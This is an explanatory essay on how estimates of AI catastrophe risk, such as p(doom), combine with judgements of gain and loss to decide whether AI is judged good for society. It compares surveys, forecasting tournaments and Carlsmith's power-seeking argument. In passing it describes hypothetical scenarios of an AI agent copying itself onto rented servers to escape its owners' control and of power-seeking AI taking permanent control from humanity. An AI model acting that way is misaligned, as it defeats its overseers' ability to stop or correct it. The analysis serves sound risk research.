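# How estimates of catastrophic risk shape judgements of whether AI is good for society

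## What people are judging when they call AI good or bad for society

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that do work that once required a human mind, such as holding a conversation, writing software or reading a medical scan. People disagree about whether it is good for society partly because they expect different things from future systems. Suppose Marta and Joel both use a chatbot at work. They agree that it saves them an hour a day, that it sometimes invents facts, that students cheat with it, and that overall they would rather have it than not. Marta calls AI good for society, but Joel calls it bad because he thinks there is a 10% chance that much more capable systems will one day kill most of humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. Marta puts that chance near zero. Using chatbots more would probably not change either person's view.

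Joel's 10% is his catastrophe probability, or p, which people who follow the subject often call "p(doom)". His verdict that AI is bad, all things considered, is his overall judgement. Marta may disagree with that verdict because her p is different, but she could also accept his 10% and still call AI good if she expected enough from the other 90% or thought the catastrophe less terrible than he does. They may also mean different things by "AI is good for society", which doesn't specify which AI, over what period, compared with what, or good for whom. Most people fill in these details without saying so, and pollsters often leave respondents to do the same.

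### Four choices that usually go unstated

Marta is thinking of the tool on her desk, while Joel is thinking of systems that surpass people, a phrase that needs defining. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys AI researchers, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

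Forecasters often use a different term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can mean something less demanding than HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. HLMI would have to be able to wire a house, which is one of the tasks in the AI Impacts survey, but AGI in the institute's sense would not, because the definition covers only non-physical tasks.

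The period a question covers matters just as much. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of American adults, included a question about the impact AI has had. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) is about effects still to come. The same person could answer the first question positively and the second negatively without changing their mind. Fear of a future catastrophe can only affect answers to the second. How far ahead people look also matters, because someone who expects thirty good years and then a disaster should be positive about the next twenty.

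The judgement also depends on the baseline, the alternative with which a person compares AI, such as a world with no AI, a world where AI develops more slowly, or the world as it is now. Suppose AI helps to find a cure in 2030 that researchers would have found in 2040 without it, or in 2033 with slower AI. Patients gain ten years of access to the cure compared with a world without AI, but only three compared with a world where AI develops more slowly.

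Harm also has to be judged against a baseline. A YouGov question about the most likely causes of human extinction includes nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, all of which could happen without AI. If AI would help to prevent one of them, Joel's 10% overstates how much AI adds to the total danger, and only the added danger counts against it. Grace and colleagues did ask one question with an explicit comparison. It asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, from much slower than the current speed to much faster. But a researcher could answer "somewhat slower" and still think, without contradiction, that AI is far better than no AI.

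Whether AI is good can depend on whose good is being judged. A programmer who doubles her output with AI may gain while a colleague loses a job. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos that allowed for this by asking separately whether AI is good or bad for society and whether it is good or bad for respondents personally. "Society" can mean one country, everyone now alive, or everyone who will ever live, and extinction looks much worse if people not yet born count.

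People who agree on whose welfare to consider may still disagree about which kinds of benefit matter most. The title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* illustrates the problem. Someone who cares most about longer lives and someone who cares most about contentment could believe every number in such a forecast and still reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is good for society.

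### How four surveys put the question

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asks whether AI is good or bad for society, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) to judge AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity.

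| Survey | Which AI | Period | Baseline | Whose good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | AI in daily life | None given; suggests the present | None given; "increased" hints at less use | None named; respondents report their own feelings |
| ABC News, with the Washington Post and Ipsos | AI in general | None given | None given | Society, and separately the respondent |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI in general | Next 20 years | None given | The United States |
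| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | HLMI | The long run | None given; a world without HLMI is the natural reading | Humanity |

Pew's wording hardly brings catastrophe to mind, since "daily life" suggests phones, offices and customer service lines. Joel could think about extinction when he answers, but the wording doesn't prompt him to. The question is also about feelings, which are not quite the same as a judgement of whether AI is good for society. Plenty of people are more concerned than excited when they board a plane and still think aviation is a good thing. Grace and colleagues had a related difficulty when they asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserve. They could not tell from the answers whether researchers thought a scenario deserved concern because it was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both.

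Pew's middle option is also ambiguous. Joel might choose "equally concerned and excited" because he sees a large chance of something wonderful and a small chance of something terrible. His neighbor might choose it because she expects AI to make little difference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five American surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. The ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos scale pushes people toward one side or the other. Pew also asks about AI's impact on the country over the next 20 years, in a question similar to LEAP's, and offers "an equal mix" of positive and negative as an answer.

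When asked in a poll whether AI is good or bad for society, respondents who fear a catastrophe can answer "extremely bad". But others could choose the same answer because of job losses or AI's effects on schools. The same poll also includes extinction in a separate list of risks, alongside hacking and lost jobs, so the good-or-bad question doesn't have to be the only measure of concern about that risk.

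LEAP's question has a 20-year horizon, so a catastrophe in 2040 would count towards the answer but one in 2060 would not. A subtler problem is that forecasters have to sum up a range of possible futures in a single answer. A forecaster who sees a 90% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of a disastrous one might report the most likely outcome and answer "positive", or weigh both outcomes together and answer "negative". Both are reasonable readings of "overall impact", and the answer alone doesn't show which one she used.

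The AI Impacts question avoids this problem by asking respondents to assign a probability to each of five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Every respondent therefore sees extinction named and must estimate the probability of the category that includes it. Of the four questions, only this one yields a rough probability of catastrophe, and it is imprecise because "extremely bad" can cover outcomes other than extinction. The question also has little to do with everyday tools like the chatbot on Marta's desk.

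The question at the far end comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Roser quotes: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It covers only the risk of catastrophe and leaves out AI's benefits. Someone who thinks that AI is the best thing ever to happen to humanity, and that it has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, could honestly answer "very concerned".

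### Catastrophe, extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

In Joel's 10% estimate, a catastrophe is an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Extinction is the narrower case in which nobody is left. Permanent disempowerment means that people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never again decide their world's future. A plague that killed half of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment.

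Surveys often use the narrower terms. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording excludes a plague from which society rebuilds, so someone with consistent beliefs should answer with a probability no higher than the one they give for catastrophe in the wide sense, and perhaps a little lower.

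Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct advanced AI systems. It describes a situation rather than a final result, and could lead to extinction, permanent disempowerment or only a temporary scare. For example, an AI agent could copy itself onto rented servers and run outside its owners' control for a month, without causing any deaths, until engineers found and deleted the last copy.

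Catastrophe can also happen while people are firmly in control of AI. Grace and colleagues list eleven worrying scenarios, including one where dangerous groups use AI to make engineered viruses. The AI in that scenario does exactly what its users want. In another, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations. If such a regime covered the world and could never fall, most of humanity would have permanently lost its say over the future, even though the rulers could still switch the systems off. A third scenario, in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, is closer to what people usually mean by loss of control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction for the general public, treating future AI as a threat to humans separately from people who use AI to harm others.

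AI Impacts built this distinction into its questions. It asked some respondents how likely AI advances of any kind were to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so anyone who answered both questions consistently would give the second a probability no higher than the first.

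"Losing control" has another, everyday sense. The ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll included a question about the risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Someone who can't plan their week without a chatbot has lost some of that ability, but the company that runs the chatbot can still retrain it or turn it off.

### What the 10% means, and what "if" does to a verdict

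When Joel says there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, he is reporting a degree of belief. He is about as confident of a catastrophe as he would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten on a single blind try. His figure isn't a frequency, like an insurer's figure for house fires, because nobody can run the coming century a hundred times and count the disasters. Marta can look at the same evidence and be less confident without either of them having made an arithmetic error.

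Much of what surveys collect about risk is not a probability in this sense. YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. That gives a ranking, but someone can rank a cause first and still think its chance is one in a million. Respondents to the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll could call a risk "high", but the word can mean different probabilities for different risks. A person might use it for a better than even chance of job losses and for a 3% chance of extinction.

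A conditional judgement is a verdict made under an assumption, which the person judging need not believe. Someone who expects rain can still say, "If it doesn't rain, the picnic will be lovely." The AI Impacts question on long-run impact is conditional because respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, so even a researcher who thinks HLMI will never come can answer it. LEAP's panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then made a conditional forecast of the year this would happen, assuming it happens at all.

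Mixing up conditional and unconditional estimates can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose Joel thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nothing else could cause one, his overall estimate is half of 20%, or 10%. Comparing his 20% with another person's 10% would suggest that they disagree, but the 10% might be an overall estimate that matches his.

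The opposite assumption is also possible. If Joel knew that no catastrophe was coming, he might well say that AI is good for society, for much the same reasons as Marta. Their conditional judgements would then match, and they would disagree only about how likely the catastrophe is and how much it should count.

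## When a risk estimate changes the verdict

To reach a verdict from his 10% estimate, Joel has to combine it with how much better AI would make things if all goes well and how much worse if it doesn't. The standard way is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

In the simplest version there are only two outcomes. Set the value of the baseline at zero. Without a catastrophe, the world ends up better than the baseline by some amount G, the gain. With one, it ends up worse by some amount L, the loss. Catastrophe has probability p, so avoiding it has probability 1 − p, and

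expected value = (1 − p)G − pL

AI counts as good when this is above zero, which means that (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives

p < G/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It depends only on the ratio of L to G, so Joel doesn't need a unit of value, but he does have to decide how many times larger the loss would be than the gain. If the loss equals the gain, the break-even probability is 50%. If the loss is ten times the gain, it is 1/11, or 9.1%, and if the loss is a thousand times the gain, it is about 0.1%. Equivalently, AI is worth the risk if the odds against catastrophe are longer than L/G to one.

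All this assumes that G is positive. Someone who thinks AI will leave society worse off even without a catastrophe, because of lost jobs or ruined schools, should call it bad at any p, including zero.

### Four people and two numbers

Suppose Marta's "near zero" is 1%, and she and Joel both think a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as success would be good. Ruth shares Joel's 10% but thinks the loss is four times the gain. Owen shares Marta's 1% but thinks the loss is a thousand times the gain, perhaps because he counts everyone who would never be born. In the table, each person's G is 1.

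| Person | p | L/G | Break-even | Expected value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1% | 20 | 4.8% | +0.79 | Good |
| Joel | 10% | 20 | 4.8% | −1.10 | Bad |
| Ruth | 10% | 4 | 20% | +0.50 | Good |
| Owen | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | −9.01 | Bad |

Joel and Ruth have the same p and reach opposite verdicts. Discussing whether AI systems will escape human control would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about that. Marta and Ruth differ tenfold in p but both call AI good, and Joel and Owen also differ tenfold but both call it bad. Marta and Joel are the pair whose disagreement is about p, because they have the same break-even and it lies between their estimates.

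If reassuring research halved everyone's estimate, Joel's would drop to 5%, just above his break-even, and a little more good news would change his mind. Owen's would drop to 0.5%, and he would still think AI is a terrible idea. If alarming research doubled everyone's estimate instead, Ruth's would land exactly on her break-even of 20% and the other three verdicts would stay the same. Whether a change like this alters a verdict depends on the ratio of the estimate to the break-even, not the gap in percentage points. Owen's original 1% is less than one percentage point above his break-even, but it would have to fall tenfold to reach it.

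People sometimes confuse the two numbers. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. This break-even of 2% implies that he considers the catastrophe about 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. One commenter called his position inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 0.3. The commenter was disputing Aaronson's p, not his break-even.

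But Aaronson hadn't given a p. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he noted that some readers had mistaken the 0.02 for his estimate of the risk. He then estimated a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. His break-even for AI is higher than 0.02, because the Faust bargain offers only knowledge, and he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. Including that benefit raises G, and the break-even with it. He favored going ahead "with extreme caution".

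*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives a far higher break-even. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Each person would lose 40 years if the launch killed everyone and gain 1,360 if it succeeded, so the break-even is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which lowers the break-even to 33%. Both figures count only the remaining lifetimes of people who already exist, so Owen would say that they leave out most of what extinction destroys.

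The formula also lets us infer someone's values from their verdict. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has said he probably agrees with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity is about 10% or 20%. According to the Pakistani newspaper The News, he added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". If he was weighing expected values, he must think extinction is less than four times as bad as success is good at a 20% risk, or less than nine times as bad at 10%. Most people would probably find those ratios low. But he didn't show a calculation, and he may have meant only that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Anyone with a p below 50%, including Joel, believes that, whatever their verdict on AI.

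### When there are more than two outcomes

The same method works for the five outcomes in AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence. Hana, an invented researcher, answers as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Value to Hana | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% | +100 | +25 |
| On balance good | 30% | +20 | +6 |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −20 | −3 |
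| Extremely bad | 10% | ? | ? |

Her 10% for the worst outcome is not unusual. IFLScience reports that 38% of the respondents gave it at least that much. The first four rows add up to +28, so the verdict depends on what she puts in the last row.

| Value of the worst outcome | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −10 | +18 |
| −200 | −20 | +8 |
| −280 | −28 | 0 |
| −500 | −50 | −22 |
| −10,000 | −1,000 | −972 |

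If Hana thinks the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good, she should call the technology good. She should call it bad if she thinks the worst outcome is more than 2.8 times that bad. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, so her survey answers would be too, and nobody could tell from them whether she thinks AI is good for society.

G is the average value of all the outcomes that could happen without a catastrophe. For Hana, it is 28 divided by 0.9, or about 31, far below the 100 she gives the best outcome. Two people can therefore agree on p and on how terrible a catastrophe would be, and still have very different break-evens, because one expects much larger benefits from AI than the other does.

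*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists made-up scenarios that illustrate this. In each, doom follows if AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives, takes over the important decisions, and has either goals that conflict with human flourishing from the start or goals that are good at first but that nobody can correct later. In one scenario, arrival, takeover and each of the two goal failures have a 50% chance, which makes the probability of doom 19% and the probability of "cornucopia", a world of vast abundance run by well-behaved AI, 6%. In another, arrival is certain, takeover has an 80% chance and each goal failure has a 10% chance. The probability of doom falls only to 15%, but that of cornucopia rises to 65%.

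### The premises

Written out as an argument, the case for judging AI this way has three premises:

1. All the outcomes fit on a single scale of value, so that it makes sense to call a loss ten times as large as a gain.
2. A person can give each outcome a probability.
3. The correct verdict is the one that follows from the probability-weighted sum.

If all three are true, AI is good for society when the sum is positive and bad when it is negative. People have objected to each of the three.

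Placing cures for cancer and human extinction on a single scale seems hard. Economists usually do it by asking people which gambles they would take. If Joel is indifferent between the baseline and a gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of success, then for him the loss is 19 times the gain. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions of consistency must have a scale of this kind. Aaronson's Faust parameter describes the same sort of gamble. The method can expose contradictions in Joel's preferences, but he can't use it to find out how bad extinction is, because he has to know his break-even risk before he can work out his ratio.

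Hinton himself doubts the probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates Axios collected vary widely. The highest is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But a verdict requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. Throughout Hinton's own range of 10% to 20%, someone who thinks the loss is 20 times the gain should call AI bad, and someone who thinks it is twice the gain should call AI good. The choice between 10% and 20% matters only to people who think the loss is between four and nine times the gain.

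The weighted sum ignores how a risk is spread. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his probability of doom could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence launches. His simple model therefore treats a 10% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of one person in ten. Hardly anyone sees these as the same. Some people would find the certain deaths more monstrous, while others would much prefer them because the survivors could carry on. Adding a separate penalty for extinction would account for the second reaction, but the first may require a different rule that forbids some gambles whatever the total.

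### What if the values are invented?

Joel made up his figure of 20, and everyone else in the table made up theirs. No one has measured how bad the end of humanity would be, and a precise-looking break-even of 4.8% could make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

The arithmetic is still useful when a value is uncertain, because one can calculate how large it would have to be to change the verdict. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for scientific progress in general, which could produce knowledge that helps to cause extinction. Superforecasters' answers implied an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year, and domain experts' answers implied about 1 in 4,375. The paper calculates how much humanity's later future would have to be worth for the risk to cancel out the benefits of one more year of science. On the superforecasters' numbers, that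 future would have to be worth between 19,000 and 91,000 years of life for the whole present population at today's living standards, depending on how the paper models the health benefits. On the experts' numbers, between 95 and 472 years would be enough.

Those figures are useful even to a reader who has no idea what the future is worth. Whichever group is right about the risk, the extra year of science is good if the future is worth less than 95 years and bad if it is worth a million. If the future is worth between 472 and 19,000 years, the verdict depends on which group the reader believes, and a better forecast would be very useful.

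The same exercise can show that people are arguing about the wrong number. Growiec and Prettner calculate break-even values of p of about 45%, 0.28% and 0.001% from a model in which they vary only how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Whether p is 10% or 20% doesn't change any of the three verdicts, which differ because of how much a very rich society gains from becoming even richer.

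Sometimes the method gives no answer. A person might put p between 1% and 20% and think the loss could be anywhere from two to two thousand times the gain. The break-even value of p then ranges from 33% down to 0.05%, so AI counts as good under some combinations of these estimates and bad under others. "I don't know" is a reasonable verdict in that case, and a more precise estimate of p alone might not settle the question.

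### Good on balance, or worth building now?

A positive expected value means that AI beats the baseline, but building it more slowly could be better still. Suppose that the gain is 100, the loss is 500 and p is 10% if companies carry on at full speed. The expected value is 90 − 50, or +40, so AI is good on balance. Now suppose that a slower course would cut p to 2% but lose a tenth of the gain through delay. Its expected value is 88 − 10, or +78. Someone who accepts these numbers should call AI good for society and also want it to slow down. With p at 2%, the slower course would remain the better choice unless the delay lost more than about half of the gain.

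Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Even if the surgery is well worth having, the patient may do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, provided the wait isn't too long. For this reason, he treats "launch now or never" and "when to launch" as separate questions, and his 97% figure applies only to the first. Even after working through the timing, he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

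Safety regulators also usually require risks to be lower than break-even. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Most passengers would presumably still board at one in a million, because they want to get where they are going. The stricter limit makes sense because manufacturers can meet it. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. These are rates per hour or per year of operation, so they can't be compared directly with a one-off p like Joel's. But someone can want AI to meet a standard of that kind without thinking that AI is bad on balance.

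Someone can also judge advanced AI to be bad for society and still have a reason to help build it. Suppose that the loss is 2,000 and the gain is still 100. If a careful company builds advanced AI with a p of 10%, the expected value is −110. If a reckless rival builds it first with a p of 20%, the expected value is −320. Someone who wishes that nobody would build it could therefore still choose to work for the careful company. Growiec and Prettner point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned probabilities of doom of around 10% to 25% and continued building. This isn't in itself a contradiction, but the argument is suspiciously convenient, since every company can assume that its rivals are the reckless ones.

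If everyone reasons like this, they can all end up with an outcome none of them wanted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a collective action problem and proposes a treaty to solve it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason to hope that self-interest could be enough. It models two competing states, each with its own threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is its best response to the other. The thresholds depend on how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner stands to gain. In some cases the leader does best to pause while the state behind does best to race, although both face the same probability of catastrophe.

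## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

Joel could have reached his 10% by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, by comparing AI with something that has already happened, or by adopting the average answer of people who have thought about the question longer than he has.

### Multiplying six guesses

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) worked through the best-known chain of steps to estimate how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will permanently take control from humanity. Each probability in the chain assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

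| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands the uses of power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
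| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Joel would count the catastrophe as complete at step five. Carlsmith includes the sixth step because some people think a world run by AI could still be good. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

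Small changes of opinion have large effects on the total because it comes from multiplying probabilities. Steps three and five are both 40%. If both were 80%, the total would be about 21%, and if both were 10%, it would be 0.3%. When Carlsmith used low guesses for the steps, the total was about 1%, and with high guesses it was about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

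Arguments with more steps also tend to produce estimates that are too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true when they estimate a later one. Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps and got about 5% again, but by then he was used to the original numbers. His total leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people deliberately using AI to seize power, so someone who accepts all six figures should have a p somewhat above 5%. On the other hand, he has a general sense that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong.

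An estimate built from a chain of steps is still easier to argue about and revise than a bare "10%", because readers can change one step and recalculate the total. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first step certain can replace its 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%.

Analogies are vaguer. A common one is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas engineers can shape the systems they build. The comparison might reasonably make Joel worry, but he can't use it to decide whether to put p at 1%, 10% or 50%.

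### A summit and a tournament

If Joel turns to other people's estimates instead, the answer depends heavily on whom he asks. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

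The Forecasting Research Institute had found much lower figures in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in an essay critical of such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give these figures for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

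| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The summit's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are answers to different questions. The summit asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while the 0.38% covers only extinction caused by AI. For extinction from any cause, the tournament medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so including disempowerment probably accounts for part of the gap. Another refused to count a future in which people deliberately hand over to successors who share many of their values. The tournament also asked about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is closer to Joel's idea of a catastrophe.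 *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports medians of 12% for experts and 2% for superforecasters on that question.

Even among superforecasters, the estimates varied enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that some participants, most of them superforecasters, entered a risk of exactly zero. Taken literally, a risk of zero would make AI worth having no matter how terrible extinction would be. These participants presumably meant that the risk was tiny.

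*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a tournament that brought together subject experts and skilled forecasters and offered them prizes, in the hope that they would argue until they agreed. They argued for months and hardly changed their views. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up study in which many of the disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If so, more months of the same debate would probably not have brought them closer to agreement.

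Neither group is a random sample. People who think extinction is a remote possibility rarely devote their careers to preventing it, and the published summit results include a warning about this. Carlsmith says the same of himself and of the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with. The superforecasters were selected for accuracy on short-term questions, which has less to do with fear of AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting also attracts people who worry about extinction. None of this shows that the high numbers are wrong. One person may join the field because she has examined the evidence and found it alarming, while another may become alarmed because all his colleagues are, and their survey answers would look the same.

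### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers first listed ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

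Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, calculates that the change of format made the first figure 750,000 times smaller. Such a change would also greatly affect whether AI is judged to be worth the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, AI is worth the risk when the loss is less than 49 times the gain, whereas if the chance is 1 in 30 million, the loss could be almost 30 million times the gain.

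The researchers changed both the form of the answer and the examples that came before it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Percentages may draw people toward whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of rare events may draw them toward very small odds. Many respondents may have believed only that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and picked a number that seemed to express that in the format they were given. If so, neither median is much of a guide to the public's p.

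Wording might affect experts' estimates less, since many had settled views before anyone asked them. Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, replied to Bouchard that the result reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities more than a general effect of wording. But wording affects experts too. Bouchard cites an AI Impacts survey in which researchers' median date for full automation moved by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Nobody has repeated the percentage-or-odds experiment on AI experts, so we don't know how much their 3% depends on being asked for a percentage.

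### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI. One way is to cite similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents, but human extinction has no such record. Forecasters have instead used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these are weak evidence about whether people would lose control of superintelligent AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

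The second way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI risk, which depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies respond to them.

The remaining evidence, a forecaster's track record, is little help in judging their estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it. The other does too, except that it never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore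 have an excellent record on elections and wars while exaggerating the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

The first of these rules, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure how small a risk is therefore has a reason to report a figure near the top of her range. Nobody would be around to score a forecast of extinction if it came true, so the tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked in other settings, but it works less well if everyone shares a mistake or if later forecasters start from the medians that earlier ones published.

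Pooling forecasts has the same limit. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This large gain comes from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. If most of the summit's attendees overestimate the risk because they have all read the same books, adding more attendees' forecasts won't bring the median down.

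### What the track records do show

Forecasters do have track records on nearer-term, more ordinary questions, and superforecasters did badly on those about AI. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

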